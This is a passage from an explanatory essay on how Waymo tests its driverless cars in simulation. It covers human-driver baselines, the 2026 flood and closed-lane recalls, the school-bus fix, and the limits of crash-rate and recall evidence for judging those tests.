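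A simulated conflict also needs a pass mark, because no driver can avoid every collision. Waymo uses a model of a human driver called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict), which is never drunk, tired or distracted but still needs time to react. This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes distracted. Testers put the model and Waymo's software in the same conflict and compare how often each collides and how severe the injuries would be.

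Waymo made a similar comparison after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked car, and Waymo said that its taxi braked from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact. The company claimed that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at a significantly higher speed.

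Such a claim depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. Suppose a child appears 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 17 miles per hour that can brake at 8 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes after 0.6 seconds hits the child at about 4 miles per hour, and one who brakes after 0.9 seconds at about 14. A comparison that starts both drivers in the same situation also ignores that a careful person might already have slowed down on seeing a double-parked car near a school. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation, which it describes in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

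### A generated flood and real ones

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates virtual environments. Waymo (2026) says the simulator can generate virtually any scene, as both camera images and laser data. Its examples include a tornado and a suburban cul-de-sac under floodwater with furniture floating in it. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the advantage is that a model trained on a huge variety of videos can show situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered. These are company claims, and no independent evaluation appears to have accompanied the launch. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo also uses the generated worlds for training, which could inflate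 the results of tests in similar worlds.

Two months later, two of its cars got caught in real floods in San Antonio, Texas. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that an empty taxi had to be pulled from high water on 4 April. On 20 April, a flooded creek swept away another empty taxi, and crews recovered it four days later.

Waymo responded with a recall that became public in May and covered all 3,791 driverless cars with the software, few of which had driven into water. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car was on a road with a 40 mph speed limit when it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The sensors had therefore worked at least partly, and the failure was in how the car responded. The filing's chronology begins on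 20 April and does not mention the incident of 4 April.

Waymo restricted its operations the same day as an interim measure, using weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy, and Waymo does not seem to have published one since. Its spokesperson called the problem "an area of improvement" and said the company was working on additional software safeguards.

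The announcement shows that the World Model can generate a flooded scene, but not that Waymo tested its cars in one. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the World Model failed or that Waymo ignored its own simulator. Such a test would have to put the flood on a fast road, let the driving software react to it, and count driving into deep water as a failure. Engineers would then have to correct the software and check the correction. The published example also differs considerably from the real case, because a car travelling at 40 miles per hour and braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 53 metres to stop. It therefore has to assess the water from much further away than in a cul-de-sac.

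Choosing the failure property is difficult here. A rule against entering any standing water would fail a car for driving through a puddle. In early May, a Waymo in Austin stopped at water on the road and blocked traffic, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*, while witnesses said that human drivers in the next lane got through easily. A better rule would set a maximum depth, but then the simulator has to model the water's depth and its effect on the car accurately. A learned simulator may get this wrong and show the car emerging safely, much as the robot simulators showed missed grasps as successes.

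Flooding was also hardly an unknown hazardous scenario in the sense of ISO 21448, at least by February, when Waymo mentioned it in an announcement. The engineers may not have known how their car would behave in flooding, but they could have found out with a closed-loop test.

### Closed lanes and repeated repairs

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, after cars drove at speed into closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases. In six of them, on 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking the entry ramp as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognise and respond to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

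The filing gives two causes. In some cases the car did not recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A hazard analyst could probably have listed both in advance. Simulation is the tool for finding out when a particular version of the software makes the wrong choice, and the test has to include the construction zone and another hazard together, because the car might pass a test with only one of them.

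At half a million trips a week, 13 entries in just over five weeks is about one in 200,000 trips, although most trips probably do not use a freeway. But seven of the entries happened on one day. Every car runs the same software, so a layout that causes one car to fail may cause all the others that pass it to fail too. The failure probability at a particular site could therefore be close to one, and a tester who estimated only an average rate would miss this. The filing does not include the number of cars that passed the same cones correctly.

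Waymo began installing corrected software on 16 June, and all its driverless vehicles had it by 29 June. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Quartz (2026) quotes the company as saying it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving while it made improvements.

The problem came back in the autumn. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the cars from its freeways in November after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed another recall, for which it was still developing a remedy. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news site's summary of the filing, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9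 November. Waymo said the incidents arose in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries. They may have had different causes from those in the spring, but the June update did not solve the problem of closed lanes in general.

School buses show a similar pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 recall of software that let its cars drive on after stopping for a school bus, while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

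How Waymo tested these corrections is not publicly known. If it replayed the known incidents in simulation, the new software could have passed every one and still failed in a slightly different situation, as TaxiNet did after retraining. Searching for failures in variations of each incident, with the cones, signs and traffic moved, is a harder test than an exact replay.

A second recall in November concerned a mistake similar to the one in Tempe. A Waymo stopped at an intersection when a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Something then blocked its view of the officer, and the car drove on and collided with another vehicle. Waymo's software seems to have lost the instruction once the officer was out of view, much as Uber's lost a pedestrian's history when her label changed. Tests on single images cannot reveal either mistake, because the software may interpret each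 image correctly, and the error is in what it retains from one moment to the next. Waymo completed an update on 6 November.

### Crash rates and recalls

Waymo responds to critics by saying that its cars crash less often than human drivers do. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports the company's claim, based on 170 million driverless miles, that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. That would mean about 92% fewer such crashes per mile.

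This is potentially much better evidence about overall safety than a list of recalls, because it counts the miles on which nothing went wrong. It also does not depend on a simulator. But the result depends on which human drivers Waymo compares itself with. Their cities, types of road and weather have to match Waymo's, which is harder when Waymo withdraws its cars from freeways or from roads that might flood. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, while automated-car companies have to report theirs to NHTSA, which would make the human drivers look safer than they are.

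The mileage is still too small to say much about deaths. At the average rate that Arief and colleagues cite, human drivers would have about two fatal accidents in 170 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have roughly a 12% chance of having none. The claim about pedestrians covers crashes of all severities, which are far more common, so the same mileage can support a much firmer conclusion.

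A fleet can have a low crash rate and still be recalled several times. Most of the closed-lane incidents hurt nobody and hardly affect the crash rate, but a car that drives into a construction zone puts workers at risk even if it hits no one. The crash rate also averages over millions of ordinary trips, so it can stay low even if the cars handle one rare situation badly every time.

We can learn even less from the recalls about how well Waymo's simulations work. The recall notices list failures that got through the tests, but the public does not know how many the tests caught. If ten serious faults reached the road in a year and engineers had found 990 others in simulation, the tests would have caught 99% of the faults. If engineers had found only ten others, the tests would have caught half. The recall notices would be the same in both cases. Waymo could answer part of the question by publishing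 whether its tests before April 2026 included a flooded road with a 40 mph limit and, if so, what the car did there.
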